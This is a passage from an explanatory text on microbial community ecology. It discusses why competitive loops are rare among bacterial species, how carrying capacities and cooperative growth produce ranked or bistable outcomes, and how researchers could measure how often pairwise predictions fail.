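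In the simulations by Park and colleagues, loops made up about 3% of such trios. Loops and ranked trios both lasted about five mutations on average, so loops were rare because they seldom formed. Compared with trios drawn from random matrices, members of loops were less alike and members of ranked trios were more alike.

Park and colleagues therefore expect loops to arise more easily when unrelated types come together than when types evolve from one another. This expectation makes the bacterial results harder to explain, because even fewer loops appeared in experiments with several different species than in the simulations.

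Differences in carrying capacity could be part of the answer. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi point out that the relative effect Aᵢⱼ equals the effect per individual multiplied by the ratio of carrying capacities, Kⱼ/Kᵢ. Suppose every species affects every other by −0.8 per individual. A species with a carrying capacity of 1.5 then has a relative effect of −1.2 on one with a capacity of 1, and experiences an effect of about −0.53 in return, so it wins. No loop can form because the species with the larger capacity has the advantage in every pair.

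The share of loops in simulated communities approached 25% as the number of species grew when effects were purely random. The random model therefore reproduces the large share of excluding pairs but not the ranking. When Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi added unequal carrying capacities, a strict order of which species affects which, or competition for one resource with exchange of by-products, loops became much rarer and emergent coexistence remained. They had no measurements to support their values for the by-product model, so that model shows only what is possible.

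Loops do occur among strategies within a species, as in the male side-blotched lizards that Park and colleagues mention. Some males guard several females, some guard one, and some mate secretly with females that other males guard. The rarity of loops among bacterial species is therefore weak evidence about how often they occur among behavioural strategies.

### Bistable pairs that matched the whole community

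Pairwise predictions did better in an experiment with six species from the human respiratory tract. Lopes, Amor and Gore (2024), in *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability*, grew five bacteria and a yeast together and diluted them 100-fold every day for five days. Six replicates started with equal amounts of each species but reached three different outcomes. *Staphylococcus epidermidis* dominated two, *Staphylococcus aureus* dominated two, and the other two contained mostly *S. epidermidis* and the yeast.

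The results became repeatable when one species started at 95% and the other five at 1% each. Four of the six species eliminated all their competitors in all six replicates when they started at 95%. The researchers tested all six pairs of these four species, starting with either member at 99%, and every pair was bistable.

In a matrix game, these pair outcomes would imply exactly four stable equilibria, each with one of the four species alone. Each invasion rate is negative, so a population of any one species resists invasion by the other three. Any mixture would have a negative average payoff, so it could not be stable.

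The match is impressive but not quite a prediction, because Lopes and colleagues chose the four species after seeing which ones could take over the full community. A forecast would also need the results of the pair contests that involve the other two species. The pair outcomes are also not enough to tell which species will win when they start in equal amounts.

A further experiment adds evidence that pairwise interactions explain the community's behaviour. Three of the four species grow poorly when scarce, because their members help one another grow. Among these, *Moraxella catarrhalis* declines when its density is below about 100,000 cells per millilitre. Adding glutamate, a nutrient, removed this effect of scarcity in the two *Staphylococcus* species and reduced it in *M. catarrhalis*. Fewer pairs were then bistable, and the full community had fewer stable states.

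In the researchers' model, difficulty in growing when scarce creates bistability. Suppose that a competitor reduces a newcomer's relative growth rate by 0.6. A newcomer that grows at rate 1 when scarce has an invasion rate of 0.4, so it can invade. If it grows at only 0.3 when scarce, its invasion rate is −0.3 and it cannot invade, even though it may still win once common. The growth rates in this model are not linear in the densities, so a matrix of invasion rates would not describe the dynamics correctly. The list of pair outcomes matched the stable states, even though it contains less detail than the invasion rates.

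### Measuring the failure rate

To measure how often pairwise predictions fail, researchers would need to draw mixtures at random from a pool of species, without first checking that the mixtures last. They would grow mixtures of several sizes, each from several starting proportions, for long enough to distinguish slow exclusion from coexistence. They would also measure every pair's outcome and invasion rates under the same conditions, and publish their predictions before growing the mixtures.

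About 100 independent mixtures of each size would be enough to estimate the share of correct survivor lists to within ten percentage points. The two kinds of mistake need separate counts, because a sample with many extinctions rewards a rule that predicts losses. The results would point to different explanations:

| Prediction from winners | Prediction from invasion rates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
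| right | right | pair outcomes are enough |
| wrong | right | the sizes of pairwise effects matter |
| right | wrong | the rates are inaccurate, or the model is wrong |
| wrong | wrong | inaccurate rates, nonlinear growth or group interactions |

In the last case, repeating the rate measurements would show whether measurement error alone could explain the failure. If it could not, researchers could test whether two species' effects on a third are additive.

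The same design would work with little effort for strategies in a computer simulation, although the failure rate would depend on how the researcher sampled the strategies. Results from bacteria could rule out a class of models even without precise rates. If every pair in a lasting community ended in exclusion, and the exclusions formed a complete hierarchy, no competitive Lotka-Volterra model with constant pairwise effects could explain why the community persisted.
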